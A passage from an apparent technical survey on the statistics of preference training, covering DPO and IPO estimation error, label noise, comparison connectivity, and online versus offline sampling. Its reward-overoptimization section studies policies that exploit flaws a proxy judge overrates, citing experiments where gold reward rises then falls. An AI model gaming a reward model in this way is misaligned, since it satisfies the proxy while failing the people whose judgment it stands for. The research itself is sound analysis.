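A preference dataset is finite, so even a loss with the right minimum gives only an estimate. The estimate's error depends on the number of negatives per positive, how lopsided the preferences are, which comparisons link the responses, and how many labels are wrong.

### The cost of a single negative

Ma and Collins compare NCE with maximum likelihood by their asymptotic error, which is the mean squared error times the sample size as the sample grows. With $K$ negatives per positive, they prove that the two errors differ by at most

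$$\frac{C}{\sqrt K}\ \text{for the ranking form}, \qquad \frac{C}{K}\ \text{for the binary form},$$

for every $K$ above some threshold $K_0$. The proof gives no values for $C$ or $K_0$. DPO has $K = 1$, which may well lie below the threshold.

If the noise has the same distribution as the data, then at the true parameters each of the $K+1$ candidates is equally likely to be the real one. The information in one ranking decision is the average variance of the score gradients among the candidates, which is $K/(K+1)$ of the information maximum likelihood gets from one observation. The variance of the estimate is therefore $1 + 1/K$ times that of maximum likelihood, the same factor as for the binary form. With one negative, training needs twice as many examples as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy. It can need far more when the noise is easy to tell from the data.

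In simulations with 200 contexts and 100 possible labels, Ma and Collins found that the ranking form caught up with maximum likelihood as $K$ grew. $K$ mattered less with larger samples, and with a large sample a very small $K$ was enough. They also trained small language models on newspaper text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Maximum likelihood reached 111.5, while the ranking form reached 113.8 with 200 negatives and 110.6 with 1,600.

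These results apply to two-source pairs. For judged pairs, DPO is maximum likelihood for the comparisons, so it uses all the information in the labels. But each label would contain more information if it picked the best response from a larger set. When the rewards are nearly equal, picking the best of four responses gives 1.5 times as much information as picking the better of two, and no set size gives more than twice as much.

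### Which response wins, and by how much

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses $n$ times, and a share $p$ of all annotators would prefer the better one. The estimated gap is the log-odds of the observed share, and its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 comparisons, this is 0.2 at a preference rate of 50 percent and about 1.0 at 99 percent.

| Preference rate | True gap | Standard error | Better response fails to get a majority | No dissent in the sample |
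| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 46% | almost never |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 3% | almost never |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.25 | almost never | almost never |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.46 | almost never | 0.6% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.0 | almost never | 37% |

A larger margin between two responses makes the winner easier to identify but the size of the margin harder to estimate. If annotators prefer one response 99 percent of the time, 100 comparisons will make the winner clear, but the estimated margin in log-odds depends heavily on one or two dissenting votes. The estimate is 4.6 with one dissent, 3.5 with three, and infinite with none. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 2,500 comparisons.

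Real datasets are much sparser than this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public chatbot leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In preference training, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Training works only because the network computes scores from features that many responses share.

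Sun and colleagues prove that a network can still learn the reward gaps between responses under smoothness conditions, but their error bound for a gap contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor is 4 when the split is even and about 101 when $p$ is 99 percent. They advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

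They also argue that the size of a reward gap often doesn't matter, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. This holds when a developer uses the model to pick the best of several candidates, but not for DPO, whose policy depends on the exponential of the reward divided by beta. At a beta of 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the reward gap changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 7, and an error of 1.0 changes them by a factor of about 22,000.

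### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues extend this analysis from one pair to a whole dataset. The margin of a pair is the gap between its two true scores. A learned model ranks the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself.

The error depends on how the comparisons link the responses. Suppose there are four responses, with 1,000 comparisons between A and B, 1,000 between C and D, and only 10 between B and C. If all preferences are close to even, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of 0.06. The gap between A and D is the sum of three estimated gaps, so their variances add, and its standard error is 0.64. Nearly all of that error comes from the link between B and C, which has only ten comparisons. Spreading the same 2,010 comparisons evenly over the three links would reduce the standard error of the gap between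 A and D to 0.13.

Pukdee and colleagues generalize this to any class of score functions. They define connectivity as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are score functions in the class and $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair. Connectivity is low if two score functions nearly agree on every compared pair but differ on the responses that matter at test time. When every response has its own score, $\lambda$ corresponds to a standard measure of how well a graph hangs together, with responses as nodes and comparisons as links.

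The bound on the mean squared error of the learned gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$. For the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, they prove

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(\lvert\Delta\rvert \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda}\right].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true margin of a random test pair and $D$ is a constant. The complexity term Comp grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks with more data. The bound is the fraction of pairs with a margin of at least $k$, minus the share that estimation errors could reverse.

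The synthetic experiments used 16 items and a small network. Spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, most of all in small samples and for the pairs with the smallest margins. Making the negatives extremely easy or extremely hard lowered both connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and raising it helped only when margins were already large.

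They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

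SHP has the smallest margins but does better than both safety-focused datasets, as its higher connectivity would suggest. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only four datasets and they also differ in their prompts and labelers. PKU-SafeRLHF also does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity.

Margin and connectivity can pull against each other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ samples. If the rejected response is an independent sample from the same model and no single response is very common, their formula implies a learned gap of

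$$(N-1)\log\frac{u}{v}$$

between responses at quantiles $u$ and $v$ of the reward. Between the 90th percentile and the median, the gap is 0.6 for $N = 2$, 1.8 for $N = 4$ and 8.8 for $N = 16$. But the chosen response comes from the worse half of the model's output in 25 percent of pairs for $N = 2$, in 6 percent for $N = 4$ and in 0.0015 percent for $N = 16$. With a large $N$, the data therefore say almost nothing about how mediocre responses compare with one another. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the bottleneck.

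### Unanimous labels and IPO

Developers usually take both responses in a comparison from the same $N$ samples. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the better response wins every time. Pukdee and colleagues show that in that case the loss has no finite minimum unless the scores are bounded.

A dataset with one label per pair looks the same as one where annotators always agree, even if they would disagree, so the fitted gap again goes to infinity. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out, the policy then overfits for any value of beta, because any multiple of an infinite gap is still infinite.

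Real training runs stop before that point, and because pairs share weights, a label on one pair can limit the gap on another. But according to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), early stopping has to balance degenerate solutions on pairs of similar responses against underfitting on pairs that are more distinct.

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2024) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a reply. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, IPO drops the Bradley-Terry model and maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats a comparison response, minus the usual KL penalty. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward is bounded. For pairs with one label, the loss is

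$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Training stops increasing $h$ once it reaches $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this target is 5, so training raises the odds of the chosen over the rejected response by at most a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$.

If a share $\eta$ of annotators prefers a response, the IPO loss averaged over both possible labels is lowest at $h = (\eta - \tfrac12)/\beta$. IPO therefore estimates a preference rate, while DPO estimates log-odds, so IPO's errors are largest when annotators are evenly split and DPO's are largest when they nearly all agree. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a rate is 0.05 at 50 percent but only 0.01 at 99 percent. If the true rate is 99 percent but every annotator in the sample agrees, then at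 $\beta = 0.1$ the IPO target rises from 4.9 to 5.0 and the DPO target rises from 46 to infinity. The survey reports that DPO overfitted in Azar and colleagues' synthetic experiment and IPO did not.

In their work on ranking accuracy, Chen and colleagues note that IPO's bounded target can leave a pair in the wrong order even at zero loss. This happens when the reference model gives the rejected response more than $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ times the probability of the chosen one. At a beta of 0.1, eight extra tokens in the chosen response, each with a probability of one half, are enough to cause this.

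IPO also leaves other failures unfixed. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio of two probabilities but not their level. Song and colleagues prove that without full coverage, IPO's optimum can still be arbitrarily far from the reference model. In Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example, with comparison counts of 5, 5 and 50, IPO makes the best response the least likely, as DPO does.

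### Flipped labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the pair. A true preference rate $p$ then appears in the data as $e + (1-2e)p$. Its distance from 50 percent shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. Correcting for this magnifies the sampling error by $1/(1-2e)$, so getting back to the original error takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data.

| Flip rate | Error multiplied by | Data needed, multiplied by |
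| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove this for a modified loss. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss with the label as recorded and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss with the label reversed, their version is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L} - e\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2e}.$$

The noise-corrected DPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, up to normalization, the estimation error from $n$ comparisons with flip rate $e$ is of order $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$. This result requires $e$ to be known.

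In plain DPO, flipped labels cause a bias that more data cannot remove, and they compress strong preferences most. At a flip rate of 10 percent, a true preference of 99 percent appears as 89 percent, which cuts the reward gap (the log-odds of the preference) from 4.6 to 2.1. A unanimous preference appears as 90 percent, so with many labels per pair no gap can exceed 2.2. IPO also limits the gap, but by design.

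With one label per pair, the correction can make overfitting worse, because the weight of a pair in the gradient never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate, however well the policy already ranks the two responses. At a flip rate of 40 percent this minimum is 2, four times the weight that every pair has at the start of DPO. The proof assumes bounded parameters, which rules out the problem.

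The corrected loss still did well in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 pairs, 40 percent of which had flipped labels. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, the average was 0.88 for DPO, 0.82 for IPO and 0.99 for the corrected loss, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. IPO's bounded target therefore gave no protection against this kind of noise. But the task was easy, and the researchers had added the flips themselves, so the noise was exactly the kind the method assumes.

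*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that after a policy overfits to wrong labels, it also receives large updates on pairs that are merely ambiguous.

### Three sources of error in one bound

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* puts the finite-sample error together with the errors that remain under unlimited data. For a network whose scores are clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$, the excess loss is, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, no larger than

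$$\underbrace{\text{approximation error}}_{\text{shrinks with network size}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\,\text{triangle-curl}}_{\text{fixed by the annotators}} + \underbrace{8\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{shrinks with more data}}.$$

The triangle-curl is again the departure from Bradley-Terry form, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the network could fit random labels, and $M$ is $\log(1+e^{2B})$. A larger network reduces the approximation error but can raise $\mathfrak{R}_n$, and the theorem doesn't give the network size that best balances the two.

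The bound's division into separate terms is more useful than its numerical value. With 60,000 comparisons, 95 percent confidence and scores clipped at 5, the last term alone is 0.11. By the calibration inequality, an excess loss of that size could reduce accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, so the bound guarantees very little for a dataset of realistic size.

The bound also applies to an average over all compared pairs. If one kind of question makes up 1 percent of the comparisons, an excess loss of 1.0 on those questions adds only 0.01 to the total. A model with that much excess loss does worse than a coin toss on them, but its overall loss can still look very good.

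### Strong preferences and conflicts between values

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferences that annotators expressed determine others that they did not. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that when the observed preferences are close to 0 or 100 percent, a slight change in one can shift an inferred preference by an arbitrarily large multiple of that change.

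In the paper's example, 99 percent of annotators prefer $i$ to $k$ and 2 percent prefer $k$ to $j$, which implies that 67 percent prefer $i$ to $j$. If a model learns 98.01 percent instead of 99 for the first pair, the inferred preference for $i$ over $j$ drops to 50 percent. If it learns 99.99 percent, the inferred preference rises to 99.5 percent by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 96. Both models would fit the training pairs almost perfectly.

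Xu and Kankanhalli tested this with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99 percent of the time. They varied the second animal's win rate against the third from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 and never compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference for the first animal over the third swung from near 0 to near 100 percent over comparatively small changes in the data. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that most of this swing happens as the second animal's win rate against the third rises from 0 to 5 percent, but some of the observed jumps occurred elsewhere. They suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimization caused the mismatch.

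They also show that models of longer rankings have smaller sensitive regions, but this result concerns the probability of a complete ranking. The standard model for rankings still implies Bradley-Terry preferences for each pair, so an inferred pair is as sensitive as before. Asking people to rank all three options does help, because it supplies the missing comparison.

Conflicts between values are likely to have this structure. For example, someone who asks for an opinion on a poem could get one of three answers: one honest but blunt, one kind but misleading, and one both misleading and unkind. Annotators prefer each of the first two to the third 99 percent of the time, and would split evenly between the first two. The dataset has 100 comparisons of each of the first two answers with the third, but none between the first two.

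The fitted gap between the honest and the kind answer has a standard error of 1.4. An error of that size turns an even split into a predicted preference of 80 percent, and at a beta of 0.1 it changes the policy's odds between the two answers by a factor of more than a million. In 46 percent of such datasets, all the comparisons in exactly one of the two samples agree, and the unrestricted fit then predicts that one value always wins. A hundred direct comparisons would reduce the standard error to 0.2, so the predicted preference would usually lie between 45 and 55 percent.

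IPO would give a stable but insensitive result here. Suppose annotators preferred the honest answer to the bad one 99.9 percent of the time and the kind answer to the bad one 99 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply that 91 percent would prefer the honest answer to the kind one. IPO, trained on the same two comparisons at a beta of 0.1, would raise the odds of the honest answer over the kind one by only 9 percent.

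The theory therefore predicts that preference training is least accurate on questions that annotators rarely compare directly and that few comparisons link to the rest of the data. For example, a model may reliably learn to rank honesty above dishonesty and kindness above cruelty, while its ranking of honesty against kindness, when they conflict, depends on sampling noise.

The arithmetic is certain if the Bradley-Terry model holds and each answer has its own score. The animal experiment supports the mechanism in a trained language model, and the comparison of four datasets fits the claim that weak links to the test questions reduce accuracy, but neither involves a conflict between values. It is an inference that ordinary preference data contain few direct conflicts and that networks treat them as weakly linked to other questions. Pretraining could also settle such conflicts before any labels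 are used, in which case repeated training runs would give consistent results that still mispredict the annotators' choices.

A developer could test the prediction by removing all prompts where values conflict from a dataset, training models on several random resamples of the rest, and measuring how much the models disagree. If the theory is right, they should disagree more on the conflict prompts than on single-value prompts.

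## Does sampling new responses during training remove these failures?

Maximum likelihood training of an energy-based model lowers the scores of samples the model has just produced, whereas offline DPO lowers the scores of rejected responses collected before training. In online preference training, the policy generates new responses as it learns, and a judge compares them. This fixes much of the failure caused by old or incomplete data. It does not correct the judge's mistakes, and it does not help when no set of scores can represent the preferences.

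### One round of online DPO

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze the simplest online version of DPO:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge which response is better, and record one as chosen and the other as rejected.
3. Once there is a full batch of pairs, minimize the DPO loss on it.
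4. Sample the next batch from the updated policy.

The judge is usually a reward model or another language model, because human labels are slow and expensive.

Hinton's contrastive divergence also alternates between sampling and updating. As Dai and Du describe it, the sampler starts from training data and takes a few steps, so the negatives only approximate samples from the model. A language model doesn't need this approximation, because writing a response token by token gives an exact sample. The larger difference is that the positives in contrastive divergence always come from the data, while in online DPO the model writes both responses and the judge may mark either one as chosen.

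Averaging the DPO gradient over such pairs shows which responses gain. A training step moves the weights in the direction

$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(W(y)-\hat W(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where $W(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats another sample from the policy, and $\hat W(y)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards predict. At the start of training in the egg example, A, B and C beat a random sample 69, 54 and 38 percent of the time, while the predicted rate is 50 percent for each. The first step therefore raises A and B and lowers C. With a beta of 1, the pushes stop at probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the same optimum as with fixed pairs.

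Online sampling helps when probability moves to responses outside the fixed pairs. In an earlier example, the DPO loss on a fixed pair was low even though the policy gave responses outside that pair a combined probability of 0.979. If we sample the next pairs from this policy, 99.96 percent of them will include at least one of those outside responses. If the judge rates those responses worse, training lowers their probability again.

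### Fixed chosen responses and fresh rejected ones

The variant closest to maximum likelihood keeps the chosen responses fixed and samples only the rejected ones from the current policy. Pan and colleagues prove that for a small beta, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The gradient is approximately that of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

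When implicit rewards are small, every pair has a weight of about 1/2. The downward push is then an average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples, and this average is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. A language model, unlike an energy-based model, is already normalized, so it doesn't need the downward push.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this result for SPIN, a method that treats demonstrations as chosen and the model's own samples as rejected. If the logistic loss is replaced with a linear one, SPIN's expected gradient equals that of supervised fine-tuning. Sampling new responses during training, the step that offline DPO seemed to be missing, therefore adds nothing on average if the chosen responses are fixed.

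Experiments by Pan and colleagues are consistent with the theory. After training on UltraFeedback, this variant scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. After training on Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. On the GSM8K word problems, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other with either training dataset.

Their approximation requires small implicit rewards, but the density-ratio formula for two-source pairs gives the balance point for any beta. Putting the policy itself in the place of the rejected source and solving gives

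$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_w(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

When the rejected responses are sampled from the current policy and beta is 0.1, the policy ends up close to the source of the chosen responses. In the earlier bullet-point example, its use of bullet points settles at 68 percent, close to the strong model's 70 percent, whereas fixed rejected responses led to odds of about 276,000 to 1 in favor of bullet points. Once the policy uses bullet points too often, they become more common among rejected responses than among chosen ones, and training pushes them back down. The same reasoning suggests that fresh rejected responses would have kept the model that wrote 81 headings per answer from learning to do so.

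This balance depends on sampling new responses frequently. If training fully minimized the loss on each batch before sampling the next, then at a beta of 0.1 a deviation from the balance point would change sign and grow tenfold each round.

### The unbiased gradient of OnMC-PO

Chen and colleagues, whose MC-PO method picks hard negatives from existing candidates, give another argument for online training. They prove that the gradient of the logarithm of their estimated normalizing constant is unbiased if $y_0$, the candidate treated as real, is sampled from $p_\theta$, the energy-based model behind the loss. Sampling $y_0$ this way makes sets of candidates with a high estimate occur more often, by exactly the factor that cancels the estimate in the denominator of the gradient.

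However, $p_\theta$ is generally not the policy. The result also covers only the normalizing term, but training raises the score of $y_0$ as well. If $y_0$ comes from $p_\theta$, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, and the policy learns nothing.

The online algorithm, OnMC-PO, samples several responses from the policy and uses the one the judge ranks highest as the chosen response, which departs from the theorem's condition. All the learning comes from this selection, so the theorem alone cannot explain why online training works.

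Chen and colleagues divided training into three parts and generated new pairs at the start of each. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this online version of MC-PO, called OnMC-PO, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 66.9 to 72.6 percent and the Arena-Hard win rate from 76.7 to 77.7 percent. Ordinary online DPO, which picks the rejected response at random, matched OnMC-PO on AlpacaEval 2 but reached only 73.3 percent on Arena-Hard, below offline DPO's 75.9 percent. A Mistral model gained nothing from OnMC-PO.

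### Why new comparisons can teach more

Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of good answer once in a thousand responses. Among 1,000 pairs sampled from it, about two contain such an answer. If training on those pairs raises the rate to one in ten, about 190 of the next 1,000 pairs sampled from the trained model will contain one. An offline method has to keep using pairs from the reference model, where only about two in every 1,000 do.

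Kim, Yun and colleagues turn this into a theorem for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to normalization. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the features that matter under the target policy. If each batch is larger than a threshold of order $C$, every update brings the policy into a region with better coverage, so the next batch is more informative. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, they find that online DPO needs a total of order

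$$C\,\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

comparisons, while any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs at least order $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying $C$ are about 5 and 10,000.

The fast rate describes how quickly online sampling removes the penalty for poor coverage. With a fixed batch size, the error cannot keep shrinking at this rate indefinitely, because $n$ noisy labels cannot determine a reward gap more precisely than about $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the target and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences. Kim, Yun and colleagues construct a sampling scheme that developers can compute before training and that needs only two rounds, whatever the coverage. Choosing pairs well can therefore partly replace sampling new ones.

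Online sampling can only train the policy on responses it already sometimes writes. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 sampled pairs have only an 18 percent chance of containing it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a review, describes online preference optimization as reshaping a model's behavior more than extending it.

Sampling new responses also helps a policy that cannot express the rewards. In Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example, DPO lowered the average reward because some pairs were compared more often than others. Those counts no longer matter if the policy samples its own pairs. With a beta of 1 and unlimited samples, the equations balance at $t=-0.87$, where Best has a probability of 0.63 and the average reward is 1.36, close to the exact optimum of 1.42. As Best becomes more likely, comparisons between Good and Worst become rare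 and stop distorting the fit.

Some online methods also replace the reference model after each round, which has a separate effect. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze this in a simple model where a response is a number and the reward falls with its squared distance from the right answer. After $t$ rounds, the policy's average answer is off by

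$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}$$

times its initial error, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance of its answers. With a beta of 0.1 and a variance of 1, 4.8 percent of the error remains after one round and 0.5 percent after ten.

But this convergence comes from repeatedly replacing the reference model, not from sampling the current policy. The proof assumes each round has unlimited data covering every response, whatever the source. Under that assumption, replacing the reference model $t$ times has the same effect as dividing beta by $t$. In the egg example, a second round at a beta of 1 would raise A from 50 to 73 percent, the same level that one round at a beta of 1/2 reaches. After many rounds, the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, and the original reference model no longer constrains it.

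Kim, Bai and colleagues also tested two rounds of improvement on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They replaced the chosen responses with the model's own best samples, as ranked by a reward model. The first round beat ordinary DPO in 52.7 percent of comparisons, the second beat the first in 52.1 percent, and the second beat ordinary DPO in 58.6 percent. These results support the idea that better chosen responses help, but the experiment changed both the quality and the source of those responses, so it can't separate the two effects.

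### Comparisons of online and offline training

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison of the two approaches. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters, treated its judgments as the truth, and used it to relabel four public datasets, including Reddit summaries and conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The offline method trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabeled pairs. The online method first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to judge the policy's new responses. Both methods used the IPO loss.

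Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so that neither method could score higher just by changing the model more. Online training generally gave higher win rates at a given divergence and reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks. The advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

To test whether coverage explained the gap, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. The shuffled data covered the same responses, but on three of the four tasks performance barely improved over ordinary offline training. On the fourth, which used chatbot conversations, it came close to the online result. Only heavier shuffling hurt performance. The timing of a comparison therefore seems to matter, as we would expect if rejected responses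 stop being useful once the policy no longer writes similar ones.

Offline training on good responses did not close the gap either. Pairs written by the successful online policies improved the starting model only slightly, and responses close to what the starting model would write worked better. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that adding rejected responses from the model being trained helped more when the chosen responses were good. With these additions making up 10 percent of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

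Online training did not prevent likelihood displacement in the narrow sense. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the dataset's chosen responses lost probability under both online and offline training, though the effect was clearer offline. The online policies still wrote better answers than the offline policies, even though they ranked the dataset's pairs correctly less than half the time, compared with 60 to 70 percent for the offline policies. A policy can therefore write good responses without being good at ranking existing ones.

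Swamy and colleagues ask why online training should help at all, since a reward model learns about annotators only from the original pairs, and sampling from the policy adds no information about them. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and optimization is exact, online and offline training reach the same policy, regardless of which responses the original pairs cover. When training uses a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the optimal policy.

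Swamy and colleagues argue that the practical gap arises because judging a response is often easier than writing one. A network may learn a simple rule for recognizing good summaries from relatively few pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies the rule. Direct training must find the policy from the same pairs without first learning such a rule. They tested several explanations on Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts, using DPO as the optimizer for both kinds of training, and found the most support for this one. Tang and colleagues' results are also consistent with it, since their preference models reached 70 to 90 percent accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70 percent.

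In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) also identifies the explicit preference model as a key reason iterative DPO has an advantage. Zhang proposes training a preference model first, then using its predicted probabilities to train a policy offline. This can help even without new responses, because the predicted probabilities give each reward gap a finite target.

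### Reward overoptimization

A judge that scores new responses accurately on average may still be badly wrong about some of them. A reward model, for example, is itself an energy function, and training directly lowers its scores only on responses that annotators rejected. Where the training data contains few rejected responses, the model's scores are extrapolations, and some are too high. Optimizing the policy against these scores shifts probability toward the overrated responses.

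Maximum likelihood training would use the resulting samples as negatives and lower their scores. Online DPO usually leaves the reward model frozen, so the new samples train the policy but don't correct the error in the reward model.

Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that the judge overrates by 3 units of reward, and all other responses are equally good. The optimal policy for this judge produces the flaw in 2 percent of its responses at a beta of 1, in 29 percent at a beta of 1/2, and almost always at a beta of 0.1. In a fixed dataset sampled from the reference model, only about 0.2 percent of the pairs would include the flaw, so an offline policy might never learn to exploit it. Online training is much more likely to find the flaw and amplify it.

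Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such effects in 2022. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller proxy models learned from its labels. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When they optimized against a proxy, the gold reward, measured from its starting value, followed approximately

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{for best-of-}n\text{ sampling},\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{for reinforcement learning},$$

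with different constants $a$ and $b$ for the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, the gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$ sampling, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in DPO and other direct methods, often within the first pass through the data, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent it. Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern in both online and offline runs. As this explanation predicts, the preference model's accuracy fell in the online runs as the policy moved away from the original pairs.

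The advantage of online training can disappear when the reward model is poor enough. In an experiment on cross-lingual training, *CroCo* (2026) compared offline DPO with an online version that sampled 16 responses per prompt and scored them with the same external reward model. The offline version rose about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while the online version stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy increasingly produces features that the reward model overrates. This is plausible, but the scores alone do not establish it.

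Kim, Bai and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking after two rounds, but two rounds may be too few for it to appear. They kept the same reward model throughout, as did Tang and colleagues and *CroCo*, so these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a developer updates the reward model as well as the responses.

Retraining the judge on new human labels would supply the missing negatives. Once the flaw in the example appears in 29 percent of responses, about half of new pairs include at least one response with the flaw, and a hundred human comparisons would probably expose the judge's error. A hundred comparisons of the reference model's responses would most likely include no example of the flaw. New human labels are therefore most useful after the policy has moved away from the reference model, provided that annotators can recognize the flaw. If annotators share the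 judge's mistake, their labels will only confirm it.

### Preferences that fit no score

Sampling new responses cannot make annotators' pooled preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, a problem Swamy and colleagues also note, but it can change which compromise DPO reaches.

In the earlier example, 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that treats the responses equally, DPO gives B about 95 percent of the probability. If the policy samples its own pairs instead, the equilibrium gives A about 97 percent. C quickly becomes rare, so B no longer gains from beating it. Most of the comparisons that matter are then between A and B, and A wins 60 percent of those. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice between offline and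 online training determines which group's favorite wins.

When the preferences form a cycle, an online method that keeps replacing its reference model may never converge. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the policy mostly produces C. B then wins most of its comparisons and gains probability. Once B is common, A gains probability because it beats B, and once A is common, C gains probability because it beats A. The policy can keep cycling even if every label is correct and new comparisons are unlimited.

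## Which values does a preference-trained model carry to new situations?

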